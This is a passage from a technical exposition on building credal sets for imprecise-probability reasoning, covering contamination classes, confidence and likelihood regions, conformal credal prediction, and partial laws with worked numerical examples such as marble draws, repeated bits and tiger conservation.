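The slight widening after a measurement of 0 is harder to defend as a response to conflict. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld study cases in which conditioning makes bounds less precise whatever the agent observes, and their analysis includes contamination classes.

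### Why more data can make a 95% interval less secure

Now let the agent take n measurements of the same quantity, and suppose their average is 0. With the same base prior and ε = 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| Measurements | Lower probability of the interval −0.2 to 0.2 | Lower probability of the base prior's 95% interval | Half-width needed for a lower probability of 0.95, in standard errors |
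|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | above 0.999 | 0.36 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | above 0.999 | 0.055 | 3.9 |

For the fixed interval, M falls exponentially with n because values outside the interval fit the data worse and worse. The average likelihood m also falls, because less and less of the base prior lies close enough to the truth to fit the data, but only in proportion to 1/√n. So the ratio M/m goes to 0 and the lower probability goes to 1, as one would hope. The same happens for any fixed neighbourhood of the truth and any ε below 1, in ordinary problems where the base prior does not exclude the truth.

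The usual 95% interval shrinks as data arrive, but its ends stay about 1.96 standard errors from the average, so a value just outside it has about 15% of the maximum likelihood however large n is. M therefore stays constant while m falls, M/m grows in proportion to √n, and the lower probability goes to 0. The prior that produces this lower probability puts its whole 10% contamination on a single value just outside the interval. After a million measurements that value is about 0.002, and this prior predicts the data far better than the base prior does, because it concentrates so much probability on one value that fits tolerably well.

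The agent has still learned the quantity to within a few thousandths. To keep a lower probability of 0.95 after a million measurements, the interval must extend 3.9 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, but that is only 0.0039. Walley shows that the width of a closely related interval shrinks in proportion to √(log n)/√n, slightly slower than the usual 1/√n. Wasserman (1989) showed that regions containing every value whose likelihood exceeds some threshold are relatively insensitive to contamination of the prior. The usual interval in this example is such a region, so its shape is not the problem, but it is too narrow to keep a lower probability of 0.95.

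Pericchi distinguishes a class of reasonable priors, in which every member has to be an opinion the expert might hold, from a reasonable class of priors, in which only the bounds matter. The first should exclude a prior with a spike at 0.002, since nobody would have put 10% on that value before seeing the data. The second can include it, but the agent then has to accept the bounds it produces.

Berger and Berliner also consider narrower classes, including one whose contaminations must be symmetric with a single peak. Sivaganesan and Berger worked out the posterior ranges for such contaminations. Suppose the peak in the example must be at 0, the base prior's mean. Every allowed contamination then favours values near 0 over values further away, so none can lower the probability of the 95% interval below about 0.95. But if the average of the measurements had been just over two standard errors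 from 0, the interval would have excluded 0, where the restriction still allows a spike, and the lower probability would again have gone to 0 as n grew.

### Choosing ε from a known error rate

Someone who contaminates a sampling distribution can sometimes set ε from published error rates. Hampel collected rates from the 1960s and early 1970s. One source put wild values in engineering data at about 10%, and a spot check of medical data in a clinic found 8 to 12%. In readings of seismograms, 5% were certainly wrong and another 2% were suspect. Hampel concluded that 5 to 10% was the rule rather than the exception. These figures are old, and it would be better today to audit the records being used. An audited error rate gives ε a clear meaning and justifies its size. However, it justifies the class only for records collected in the same way, and it gives no guidance on how far to doubt a prior.

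Even with a known rate, letting Q be any distribution may be too cautious. *Handling mild outliers and unobserved values in compositional datasets using finite mixtures* (2026) assumes that the outliers follow a distribution with the same mean as the good data but more variation. The proportion of outliers in the population is ε, which is kept below 0.5. The resulting mixture is a single distribution with unknown parameters, so the data can provide evidence for a higher or lower ε. But the model no longer protects against other kinds of error, such as a faulty instrument that shifts every bad reading upwards.

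### Choosing ε by asking, or for a guarantee

For a prior, the builder can get ε by questioning the expert. If the expert's best estimate of an event's probability is 0.5 but they would pay at most 0.45 for a ticket on it, then ε is 0.1. A question about another event may give a different ε. The traveller who shaves a tenth off the probability of an on-time bus may not think that the chance of cancellation could be as high as 0.118, as an ε of 0.1 implies. The same ε applies to every event, though people are often surer of some parts of an opinion than others. Moreno, Martinez and Cano address this by requiring Q to agree with the base prior on whichever probabilities the expert is confident about. An elicited ε can make an agent's bets consistent with its doubts, but it is only as well supported as those doubts.

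Walley instead chose ε to limit how often an agent rejects the true value of a parameter. If ε is at least 10/19, slightly more than 1/2, an agent who rejects every value whose upper posterior probability is 0.05 or less will reject the true value at most 5% of the time. This holds for every base prior and every way of sampling. Other thresholds up to 0.1 work the same way, so an agent who uses 0.1 will reject the true value at most 10% of the time.

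Let L be the likelihood of the true value. Its upper posterior probability is at least kL/(m + kL), so it can be as low as α only when L is at most m × α/[k(1 − α)]. Since m is a probability distribution over the possible data, it sums to 1. Under the true value, the data that lead to rejection therefore have a total probability of at most α/[k(1 − α)]. With ε = 10/19, k is 10/9, and this bound is no more than α whenever α is at most 0.1.

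The guarantee makes the conclusions weak. For one red in six draws, the probability that the chance of red is at least 1/2 now runs from 0.015 to 0.458, compared with 0.048 to 0.126 when ε is 0.1. With one red in twelve draws, the upper figure falls to 0.042. The value of ε follows from the error rate the agent wants and is not based on anything about the expert, so Walley is not supposing that anyone's prior is more than half wrong.

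Some people widen a credal set to protect privacy rather than to reflect the evidence. When an organisation publishes a probability model fitted to private records, an attacker can use the exact probabilities to work out whether a given person was in the data. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (Rocchi, Stella and de Campos, 2025) proposes publishing a credal set instead, built with the IDM or by contamination, and adjusting its width to trade usefulness for privacy.

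### Choosing a set from samples that disagree

When several samples come from different places or times, their disagreement is evidence that the source varies. Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Learning Theory*, fit a distribution to each sample, surround each with its own contamination class, and take the closed convex hull of all the classes. They want the result to contain the distribution of the next, unseen sample. Their example has four samples and three outcomes:

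| Sample | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The lower probability of an event is the smallest of the four lower probabilities, and its upper probability is the largest of the four upper probabilities. The probability of outcome 1 ranges from 0.09 to 0.58, that of outcome 2 from 0.08 to 0.82, and that of outcome 3 from 0.09 to 0.68. Much of this width comes from the disagreement, since outcome 2 would still range from 0.1 to 0.8 with every ε set to 0.

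A hull suits such data better than one large contamination class. Each of the three outcomes has a minimum probability of 0.1 across the samples. These minimums sum to 0.3, so a single class that contains all four distributions needs an ε of at least 0.7. With ε = 0.7, the upper probability of outcome 1 would be 0.8, although its probability is at most 0.4 in every sample.

Caprio and colleagues treat the hull as identical to the set of all distributions that respect its bounds on events. The two sets are identical for a single contamination class, but not here. The distribution (0.58, 0.08, 0.34) respects every bound but is outside the hull, because only the second class reaches 0.58 for outcome 1, and it does so only at (0.58, 0.14, 0.28). A bet that wins 1 on outcome 2 and loses 1 on outcome 1 has a lower expectation of −0.44 over the hull and −0.50 over the larger set, so a builder has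 to say which set is meant.

The values of ε in the example are stipulated. Applying the IDM's formula to each sample would instead base ε on sample size. With s = 2, the values 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.3 would correspond to 8, 18, 6 and about 5 observations. But this accounts only for error in estimating the four distributions, not for the possibility that the next sample comes from a fifth.

Two of the four samples in Caprio and colleagues' example fall outside the set built from the other three. Without sample 3, the upper probability of outcome 2 is 0.775, but its probability in sample 3 is 0.8. Without sample 1, the upper probability of outcome 3 is 0.58, but its probability in sample 1 is 0.6. These results give reason to doubt Caprio and colleagues' view that the full set very plausibly contains the next distribution because its bounds are loose. A builder could raise the values of ε until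 every sample falls inside the set built from the others, which would at least tie those values to the variation in the data. Four samples are still very few for predicting how different a fifth might be.

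## Building a set from a confidence region

Walley set ε at 10/19 by first choosing an error rate and then finding a set that would satisfy it. A confidence region can be built in the same order, without a prior. The builder chooses a coverage level, such as 95%, and a model of how the source produces data. A rule then turns the sample into a region of distributions. The credal set is the closed convex hull of that region, and the agent applies maximin to it. Taking the hull only adds distributions, so it cannot reduce coverage.

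Martin (2018), in *Random sets and exact confidence regions*, defines coverage formally. A rule for turning samples into regions has coverage 1 − α if, for every possible value θ of the unknown parameter, the region contains θ with probability at least 1 − α when the sample is drawn under θ. The builder needs no prior because the condition applies to each θ separately.

### What coverage guarantees

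The 95% describes how often the rule succeeds over many samples, not the probability that the region from this sample is right. If six draws with replacement from the urn with at most 25 red balls out of 100 all come out red, a standard 95% interval for the chance of red runs from 0.54 to 1. The agent knows that this interval is wrong, since the chance is at most 0.25. The rule still has 95% coverage because such samples are very rare.

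If a credal set is a 95% confidence region, it contains the true distribution in at least 95% of samples. In those samples, every option's true expected utility is at least as high as its lower expected utility, the minimum over the set. Because this holds for all options at once, it still holds for the option a maximin agent chooses after seeing the data. Coverage doesn't limit how bad that choice can be in the remaining samples.

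When new data arrive, the builder recomputes the region from all the data instead of conditioning each distribution in the set. This avoids belief inertia, but the new region may include distributions that the old one excluded.

### One red in six draws

The Clopper–Pearson interval is a standard confidence region for a single chance. At the 95% level, it excludes a chance θ if a count as high as the observed one would have probability below 2.5% under θ, or if a count as low would. For one red in Walley's six draws, the two ends solve

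1 − (1 − θ)⁶ = 0.025 and (1 − θ)⁶ + 6θ(1 − θ)⁵ = 0.025,

which gives an interval from about 0.004 to 0.641. Its coverage is usually above 95%, because six draws allow only seven possible counts and the rule cannot hit the target exactly. It is 96.9% if the chance of red is 1/2 and 99.5% if the chance is 1/4.

The IDM's interval for the same sample is much narrower, at 0.125 to 0.375 with s = 2 or 0.143 to 0.286 with s = 1. With s = 1, the model's two extreme priors lead to posterior distributions for the chance of red with means 1/7 and 2/7, which are the ends of the IDM's interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from the 2.5% point of the lower posterior to the 97.5% point of the upper one. It is wider because it extends into the tails of the posteriors to cover the agent's remaining uncertainty about the chance, whereas the IDM averages over that uncertainty by taking the means.

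This difference matters more as data arrive, because the width of the IDM's interval shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the confidence interval's only in proportion to 1/√N. After 100 reds in 600 draws, the IDM with s = 2 gives 0.166 to 0.169, and Clopper–Pearson gives about 0.14 to 0.20. If the true chance is 1/6, the IDM's interval after 600 draws contains it only about 9% of the time. The IDM sets prices for a bet on the next draw and does not guarantee coverage, so this is not a defect, but an agent that wants protection against a wrong estimate of the chance should not rely on it.

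### Three categories and 300 draws

With more than two outcomes, the builder can include every distribution within some distance of the observed frequencies. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Tsachy Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003 that, for N independent draws from K categories, the probability of an L1 distance of r or more between the frequencies and the truth is at most

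(2^K − 2) × exp(−Nr²/2).

*Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) restates this bound and gives a sharper version for distributions that are far from uniform.

The L1 distance is twice the largest amount by which any event's frequency exceeds its probability. For each event, Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages, limits the probability of an excess of at least r/2 to exp(−Nr²/2). Adding these bounds over the 2^K − 2 events that are neither impossible nor certain gives the formula.

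For three categories, 300 draws and 95% coverage, the builder solves

6 × exp(−150r²) = 0.05, so r² = ln(120)/150 = 0.0319 and r ≈ 0.179.

Suppose the observed frequencies are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Within a distance of 0.179, about 0.089 of probability can shift from one outcome to another, so the first outcome's probability ranges from 0.411 to 0.589. A bet that wins 2 on the first outcome, wins nothing on the second and loses 3 on the third has an expected value of 0.4 at the observed frequencies. In the worst case, 0.089 of probability shifts from the first outcome to the third, which lowers the expected value by 5 × 0.089. The lower expectation is therefore about −0.05, and a maximin agent declines the bet.

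*On the Concentration of Empirical Means on the Simplex* (2026) explains why bounding each category separately and adding up the errors is worse than using the bound of Weissman and colleagues. The separate bounds would give a radius of 0.27 for three categories. For ten categories and 300 draws, they would give 1.00, compared with 0.26 from the Weissman bound. Even the Weissman bound is cautious, since in the three-category case a radius of about 0.13 is enough for 95% coverage if the categories are equally likely.

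### Likelihood regions

A likelihood region contains every parameter value whose relative likelihood is at least some cut-off c. The relative likelihood of a value is its likelihood divided by the highest likelihood of any value. The shape of the region depends on the data.

The usual choice of c comes from an approximation that Samuel Wilks published in 1938. In large samples from regular models, −2 times the logarithm of the true value's relative likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each free parameter. For 95% coverage, c is about 0.147 with one free parameter, 0.05 with two and 0.0002 with nine. Keeping the same cut-off while adding parameters therefore reduces coverage.

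In the example with 300 draws there are two free parameters, and the cut-off of 0.05 gives the bet a lower expectation of about 0.12. The agent now accepts the bet it had declined, although the data and the stated coverage are the same. The builder has to choose a shape for the region as well as a coverage level, because the coverage level alone does not determine the region.

Wilks's approximation can be poor in small samples. If the chance of red is 0.3, six draws produce no reds 12% of the time, and the region then stops at 0.274. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, describes a calibration that works at any sample size. For each θ, the builder computes the probability, if θ were true, of a sample that gives θ a relative likelihood as low as the observed one or lower. We can call this probability the plausibility of θ. The region contains every θ whose plausibility is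 at least α. For one red in six draws, the three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | 95% interval for the chance of red | Actual coverage if the chance is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.004 to 0.641 | 98.9% |
| Likelihood with Wilks's cut-off | 0.010 to 0.554 | 87.1% |
| Likelihood with Martin's calibration | 0.009 to 0.632 | 98.9% |

Some people choose c directly, by judging how much worse than the best fit a model can be and still be included. A c chosen this way is not an error rate. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a fair coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. The true chance of 1/2 has a relative likelihood of 0.82, so a cut-off of 0.9 excludes it. With that cut-off, the region contains 1/2 only when exactly five tosses land heads, which happens 25% of the time.

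### Credal sets over the chance itself

Each chance between 0.004 and 0.641 gives a distribution for the next draw, so the agent can use the interval to price bets on marbles. The interval helps much less with a ticket that pays 1 if at least half the marbles in the bag are red. Any one chance settles whether this ticket pays, and the interval contains both chances under which it pays and chances under which it doesn't. To price the ticket more usefully, the agent needs a credal set over the parameter, whose members are distributions over the possible chances.

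Martin builds such a set from confidence regions at every level. A distribution over the chance belongs to the set if it gives each 1 − α region a probability of at least 1 − α, so the 95% region must get at least 0.95. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) gives the same condition. The upper probability of a claim is then the highest plausibility of any chance that would make the claim true.

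For the ticket, that chance is 1/2. At that chance, samples with zero, one, five or six reds fit at least as badly as one red does, and their total probability is 14/64. The claim that at least half the marbles are red therefore has an upper probability of 0.22 and a lower probability of 0. If the set had required only that the 95% region get a probability of 0.95, the upper probability would have been 1, because that region includes chances above 1/2.

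Averaging the chance over each member also gives that member's probability of red on the next draw. Across the set, these probabilities run from about 0.05 to 0.37, which is much closer to the IDM's interval than to the Clopper–Pearson interval.

The set contains some very concentrated distributions. Jiang, Liu and Zhang (2024) show in *Finite Sample Valid Inference via Calibrated Bootstrap* that if an agent measures a quantity n times with normal error of variance 1, a normal distribution centred on the average, with variance 1/n, gives each standard confidence interval a probability exactly equal to its confidence level. But a distribution that puts all its probability on the average also meets Martin's condition, since it gives each of these intervals probability 1. *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) therefore suggests calling the set's members "over-confidence distributions". The very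 concentrated members do little harm under maximin, because less concentrated ones usually determine the worst case. But Levi's rule permits any option that is best under some member, so an agent following it could act on a very concentrated one.

Martin uses a set because of a theorem by Balch and colleagues about false confidence. If a method turns data into a single continuous distribution over a parameter, then for any probability level, there are false claims to which the method gives at least that much probability as often as one likes. Some of these claims are trivial, such as the claim that the parameter lies outside a tiny interval that happens to contain it. In Martin's more ordinary example, the true regression line crossed zero at −3, but across 1,000 simulated data sets of 25 points each, a standard Bayesian posterior tended to give high probability to a crossing above −1. With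 Martin's set, the lower probability of a false claim exceeds 1 − α in at most a share α of samples, even if the agent chooses the claim after seeing the data.

The drawback of this protection is that any claim that excludes the best estimate gets a lower probability of 0. After one red in six draws, a uniform prior gives about 97% probability to the claim that the chance of red is outside the range 0.16 to 0.17, but a maximin agent using Martin's set would pay nothing for a ticket on that claim.

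### Conformal and likelihood methods in machine learning

A classifier needs a different credal set for each input, and it may never see the same input twice. Conformal prediction handles this by measuring a trained model's errors on a separate calibration sample. In *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference*, Huang, Park and colleagues (2025) use it to surround a small model's predictions with sets that usually contain a large model's predictions. They measure the distance between the two models' distributions on each calibration input. The credal set for a new input then contains every distribution within a fixed radius of the small model's prediction. With 99 calibration inputs and a target of 90% coverage, that radius is the 90th smallest of the measured distances.

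The guarantee holds if the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs. Its distance is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time. Huang and colleagues tested the method on photographs of aeroplanes, cars and birds, with a large model that was 95.6% accurate and small models between 70% and 90% accurate. Coverage stayed close to 90% throughout, and the sets were smaller when the small model was better.

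These sets cover the large model's distribution, which may be wrong. The 90% coverage is also an average over inputs. A method that always succeeds on the easiest 80% of inputs and half the time on the rest has 90% coverage, but an agent facing a hard input has only a 50% chance of getting a correct set.

Martin's method can also build credal sets over labels from conformal scores, using each label's score as its plausibility. If every label scores below 1, no distribution can satisfy the bounds, because the labels' total probability would have to be less than 1. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) solves this by raising the highest score to 1. That removes a warning that the input resembles none of the labels, so the builder may want to report the original score separately.

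Löhr and colleagues use relative likelihood instead. They train several neural networks, start each one nearly certain of some class, and stop training each at a different relative likelihood between c and 1. The lowest and highest probabilities that the networks give a class become the bounds for that class. They measure coverage by comparing the sets with the spread of human labels, such as the 100 annotations for each item in the language dataset ChaosNLI. Lowering c raises coverage but can make the sets less useful. They also test whether wide sets can identify images unlike the training data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For photographs of house numbers, the score fell from 0.948 with c = 1 to 0.582 with c = 0.2.

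*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one trained network, which avoids the computation of training many. The method raises the model's raw score for a class by the same amount on every input until the likelihood of the training data falls to a fraction c of its maximum, then does the same while lowering the score. This gives an interval for the class's probability. The method works on large pretrained models that few users could retrain, and on the CIFAR-10 image dataset it gave a better trade-off between coverage and set size than three of the older methods. But it considers only errors that shift a class's score equally on all inputs, so it can miss an error specific to one unusual image. Neither likelihood method guarantees a coverage level. Researchers can measure coverage where many people have labelled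 the same items, but most datasets have one label per item.

### Where the guarantee fails

The calculations for marbles assume independent draws. In Kosoy's sequence, every odd-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. If the even-numbered bits are fair coin tosses, an agent that has seen 600 bits has seen only 300 tosses. A 95% interval that treats the bits as independent is then too narrow by a factor of √2, and it contains the true frequency of 1/2 only about 83% of the time. The interval also runs from roughly 0.46 to 0.54 even when the next bit is a repeat, which the agent could predict with certainty. Some bounds remain valid for dependent data, but they require assumptions about the dependence.

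If the sampling model is wrong, more data can make the confidence region exclude the true value. In the file of medical records where up to 10% are corrupt, suppose 40% of all records list a smoker but only 36% of good records do. The Clopper–Pearson interval is about 0.30 to 0.50 after 100 records, which includes 0.36, but it narrows to about 0.39 to 0.41 after 10,000 and no longer does. The interval converges to the frequency in the file, while the agent wants to know the frequency among patients. A contamination class with a fixed ε would not have this problem, because its width does not shrink to zero.

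The 95% applies to one region computed at a sample size fixed in advance. If an agent recomputes its interval after each of ten equal batches of data, the probability that at least one interval misses the truth is about 19%, and if it keeps recomputing without limit, a miss is practically certain. This matters most to an agent that waits for a favourable interval before betting, or that permanently discards every distribution outside any interval so far. A simple correction is to divide α among the regions. Dividing α = 0.05 equally among ten regions gives each one 0.005, which raises the L1 radius at 300 draws from 0.179 to 0.217. If the number of regions has no limit, the k-th can use α/(k(k + 1)), since these amounts add up to α.

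The agent must still choose α. For the bet on three outcomes, the L1 set gives a positive lower expectation when coverage is below about 87% and a negative one above that. The agent therefore accepts at 80% and declines at 95%, and the 300 draws give no reason to prefer either level. The stakes might give one, since a miss does more harm in some decisions than in others, but coverage counts harmless and ruinous misses equally. Requiring certainty does not help, because the radius grows without limit as α approaches 0 and the set eventually contains every distribution. More data can settle a particular decision. With 1,200 draws and the same frequencies, the lower expectation is positive even at 99.9% coverage.

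## Building a set from a partial law

A credal set built from a partial law contains every distribution that the law does not rule out. Building it requires no sample or best estimate, whereas the IDM, contamination classes and confidence regions all start from one or the other and also need a number, such as s, ε or α, that the sample does not determine. Kosoy describes this kind of incomplete model as a hybrid of probabilistic and Knightian uncertainty.

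Kosoy's sequence of repeated bits could come from a transmitter that sends every bit of a message twice to guard against noise. The receiver knows how the transmitter works but nothing about the message, so the message bits are the free part. These are the even-numbered bits, counting from 0.

### From the law to the set

The builder first chooses the outcomes to which the distributions assign probabilities. Here the outcomes must be whole sequences of bits, because the law relates one bit to another. A credal set for a single bit cannot express the law, since any one bit may be 0 or 1 with any probability.

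A distribution μ over infinite sequences is completely determined by the probabilities it gives to their finite beginnings. Let σ be a history, meaning the bits seen so far. Then μ(σ) is the probability that the sequence begins with σ, and μ(σ1) is the probability that it begins with σ followed by a 1. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, writes a partial law as a pair of bounds for each history:

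l(σ)μ(σ) ≤ μ(σ1) ≤ u(σ)μ(σ).

If μ(σ) is above zero, dividing by it shows that the probability of a 1 after σ lies between l(σ) and u(σ). Where the law is silent, the builder sets l = 0 and u = 1, which every distribution satisfies. For the repeated bits, the first few bounds are:

| History | Next bit | l | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | free | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | copy | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | copy | 1 | 1 |
| 00 | free | 0 | 1 |
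| 11 | free | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | copy | 0 | 0 |

The history 01 is missing because the second row forces its probability to be zero.

The credal set contains every distribution that meets these bounds at every history. One member assigns probability 1 to all the bits being 0. In another, each message bit is a fair coin toss and is then repeated. The set also covers a sender who reads the agent's forecasts and chooses each message bit to contradict them, a case that Kosoy explicitly allows.

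The law rules out many distributions but still leaves a very large set. A distribution over the first 20 bits has 1,048,575 free parameters, one fewer than the number of possible strings. Only 1,024 of those strings satisfy the law, so a distribution that satisfies it has 1,023 free parameters.

### Why the set is closed and convex

Kusum's bounds constrain conditional probabilities, which are ratios, but multiplying through by μ(σ) makes them linear in μ. If μ and ν both satisfy the lower bound at σ, then adding λ times the inequality for μ to (1 − λ) times the inequality for ν gives the same inequality for the mixture λμ + (1 − λ)ν. The same argument works for the upper bound, so the set is convex.

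The ratios lead to the same conclusion. After the history σ, the mixture's probability of a 1 is a weighted average of the probabilities under μ and ν, with weights proportional to λμ(σ) and (1 − λ)ν(σ). The weights depend on how well each distribution predicted σ, but any weighted average of two numbers between l(σ) and u(σ) is also between them.

The set is closed because each bound involves the probabilities of only two finite strings. If a sequence of complying distributions converges, those two probabilities also converge, and an "at most" inequality still holds in the limit. A strict inequality might fail in the limit. For example, a law requiring the probability of a 1 to be above 0.5 would admit 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on but exclude their limit, so the builder has to write "at least 0.5" instead.

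A credal set must also be nonempty. With two outcomes, this only requires l(σ) ≤ u(σ) at each history σ, because we can then pick a number between them at each history and multiply the resulting conditional probabilities to get a distribution. With more outcomes, the bounds can conflict. For example, three outcomes cannot each have a probability of at least 0.4.

Some regularities, such as independence between the message bits, have no linear form, and taking the convex hull would erase them.

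### What the agent will pay

Every distribution in the set for the repeated bits is a mixture, or a limit of mixtures, of distributions that are certain of one particular sequence obeying the law. The lower expectation of a ticket that depends on finitely many bits is therefore its worst payout over such sequences, and its upper expectation is its best. Before any bits arrive, the agent's prices for tickets that pay 1 are:

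| The ticket pays if | Buying price | Selling price |
|---|---|---|
| bit 1 equals bit 0 | 1 | 1 |
| bit 0 is a 1 | 0 | 1 |
| bit 1 is a 1 | 0 | 1 |
| bit 2 equals bit 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the first ten bits contain an even number of 1s | 1 | 1 |

The agent prices the first and last tickets exactly, although it doesn't know which bits will come. It has no useful price for bit 1 alone until it sees bit 0. If bit 0 is a 1, both prices for a 1 on the next bit become 1.

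Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets on either value of any bit for 0.5 each. A maximin agent refuses to bet on message bits, waits for each one to appear, and then buys the matching ticket on its copy. It gains 0.5 per pair, or 50 over a hundred pairs, whatever the message is.

This construction uses no data, and the agent pays 1 for a match before the first bit arrives. If it had instead recorded each pair as a match or a mismatch and used the IDM with s = 2, its buying price for a match would have started at 0, reached 0.98 after 98 matches, and never reached 1. It would also have needed the idea of pairing the bits. The agent with the law may have got that idea from past sequences too, but the number of past sequences does not affect its set.

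The price of 1 is dangerous if the law is false. Every distribution in the set gives a mismatch probability zero, so conditioning on a mismatch would mean dividing by zero. Kosoy avoids this by giving each history its own set, which contains every distribution over continuations that obeys the law from that point on. After the forbidden history 01, an agent using these sets still expects bit 3 to copy bit 2, though whether it should keep trusting the law is a separate question.

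### Laws about inputs, properties and noise

In the repeated-bits example, the law applies at fixed positions and determines the next bit completely, but a partial law need not do either. A law might require a 0 after three 1s in a row. Its bounds are l = u = 0 after any history ending in 111, and l = 0 and u = 1 after every other history, so which bits are free depends on the earlier bits.

A law can also give probabilities. Kusum mentions online classification, where a predictor repeatedly sees an input, predicts its label, and then learns the true label. The builder may know how labels depend on inputs without knowing who chooses the inputs or why. Suppose inputs and labels are single bits, and a label is 1 with probability 0.9 after an input of 1 and with probability 0.2 after an input of 0. The law then sets l = u = 0.9 or l = u = 0.2 before each label, depending on the input, and does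 not constrain the inputs. Before the input arrives, a ticket on a label of 1 has a lower expectation of 0.2 and an upper expectation of 0.9. Once the agent sees an input of 1, both are 0.9.

With more than two possible observations, a single pair of bounds is no longer enough, but the builder can use other linear constraints. Kosoy gives the example of observations from 0 to 3 and a law that the next one is odd. In symbols, this is

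μ(σ1) + μ(σ3) = μ(σ).

The agent will pay 1 for a ticket on "odd" and nothing for a ticket on 3. If a ticket pays the observed number, its lower expectation is 1 and its upper expectation is 3. Kosoy uses this example to show how incomplete models go beyond "sleeping experts", a machine learning setting where each expert makes predictions only at certain times. If the agent only wants to predict the next bit, the copying law fits that setting, because it amounts to an expert that makes no predictions about the message bits. A law about odd numbers does not fit, because it makes a prediction every time, but only about one property of the observation.

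Kosoy's law for the noisy sensor bounds a whole distribution by giving each of the values 0, 1 and 2 a probability of at least 0.1. A ticket that pays 1 if a particular value is observed has a lower expectation of 0.1. Its upper expectation is 0.8, because the other two values each have a probability of at least 0.1. A ticket that pays the observed value has a lower expectation of 0.3 and an upper expectation of 1.7. The 0.1 bound comes from how the sensor works, so more readings should not shrink the set.

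### When the agent's actions matter

So far the agent has only watched and bet. If its actions affect what happens next, one credal set over histories is not enough, because the set would have to leave the agent's own actions free, and the worst case would then include the agent choosing badly.

Infra-Bayesian researchers handle this by giving each policy its own credal set. A policy is a rule that picks an action after every history of actions and observations. An environment is a rule that gives a distribution over the next observation after every history and action. Together they produce a distribution over complete histories. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* starts with a set of environments, collects the distributions they produce with a given policy, and takes the closed convex hull. The map from policies to these hulls is a crisp causal law. The true environment is compatible with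 the law if the distribution it produces with each policy belongs to that policy's set.

"Crisp" means that the sets contain ordinary probability distributions. Aryal and colleagues use a more general kind of set, in which each member is a distribution multiplied by a weight, plus a constant. The law is "causal" because the environment responds to actions and not to the policy behind them, so two policies that begin with the same action have the same credal set for the first observation.

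The example in *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* is about a population of Sumatran tigers. Each year a conservation group either manages the population by preventing poaching or does nothing. If it manages the population, the tigers die out that year with probability 0.06. If it does nothing, the probability depends on how well the tigers' habitats are connected, which is hard to measure and changes over time. The group's best estimates are 0.2 for 25% connectivity and 0.08 for 50%, so it uses the interval from 0.08 to 0.2.

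The environments here are all the rules that choose a number from this interval in each year without management. A rule may choose 0.2 one year and 0.08 the next, or let its choice depend on the group's past actions. Suppose survival for two years is worth 100, a year of management costs 12, and the group stops paying if the tigers die out. The law then gives each plan its own range of survival probabilities:

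| Plan | Probability of survival | Lower expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Manage in both years | 0.884 | 65.1 |
| Manage, then do nothing | 0.752 to 0.865 | 63.2 |
| Do nothing, then manage | 0.752 to 0.865 | 65.6 |
| Do nothing in both years | 0.640 to 0.846 | 64.0 |

Under maximin, the group does nothing in the first year and manages in the second. Management costs less on average in the second year because the group pays for it only if there are still tigers. If the group had replaced the interval with its midpoint, 0.14, it would have done nothing in both years, with an expected utility of about 74.

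The group can work backwards instead of listing every plan, as *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* explains. If the tigers are still alive in the second year, managing them is worth 94 − 12 = 82 and doing nothing is worth 80 in the worst case, so the group manages. In the first year, managing is worth 0.94 × 82 − 12, or 65.1, and doing nothing is worth 0.8 × 82, or 65.6. This method is fast whenever the worst distribution in each one-step set is easy to find, as it is for an interval, where the worst case is always at one end.

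If there is only one state, the tiger problem reduces to the setting of Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. The agent there doesn't know the actions' credal sets, but it knows a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every action.

### Checking that a law can guide a choice

A true law may not help a maximin agent choose between actions. Suppose an agent is playing a board game and knows only that every state is a legal chess position. This law rules out an enormous number of arrangements of the pieces, but it still allows any move to lead to a position in which the agent is in checkmate. Every move therefore has the same lower expected utility, which is the utility of losing at once.

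The law needs to connect what the agent does now with what can happen next. If the agent also knows that its opponent can make only one legal chess move at a time, it can distinguish between its own moves that allow an immediate checkmate and those that don't, and the two kinds have different lower expected utilities. A builder can check a proposed law by calculating the lower expected utility of each policy. If they are all equal, a maximin agent has no reason to prefer one policy to another.

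The result depends on both the law and the available choices. Under the copying law, an agent that wins 1 for correctly guessing a copied bit can guarantee a win. An agent that must guess message bits instead has a lower expectation of 0 for either guess. Tossing a coin to choose its guess would raise its lower expectation to 1/2, but only given a second law that the coin lands heads with probability 1/2 whatever the message bit is.

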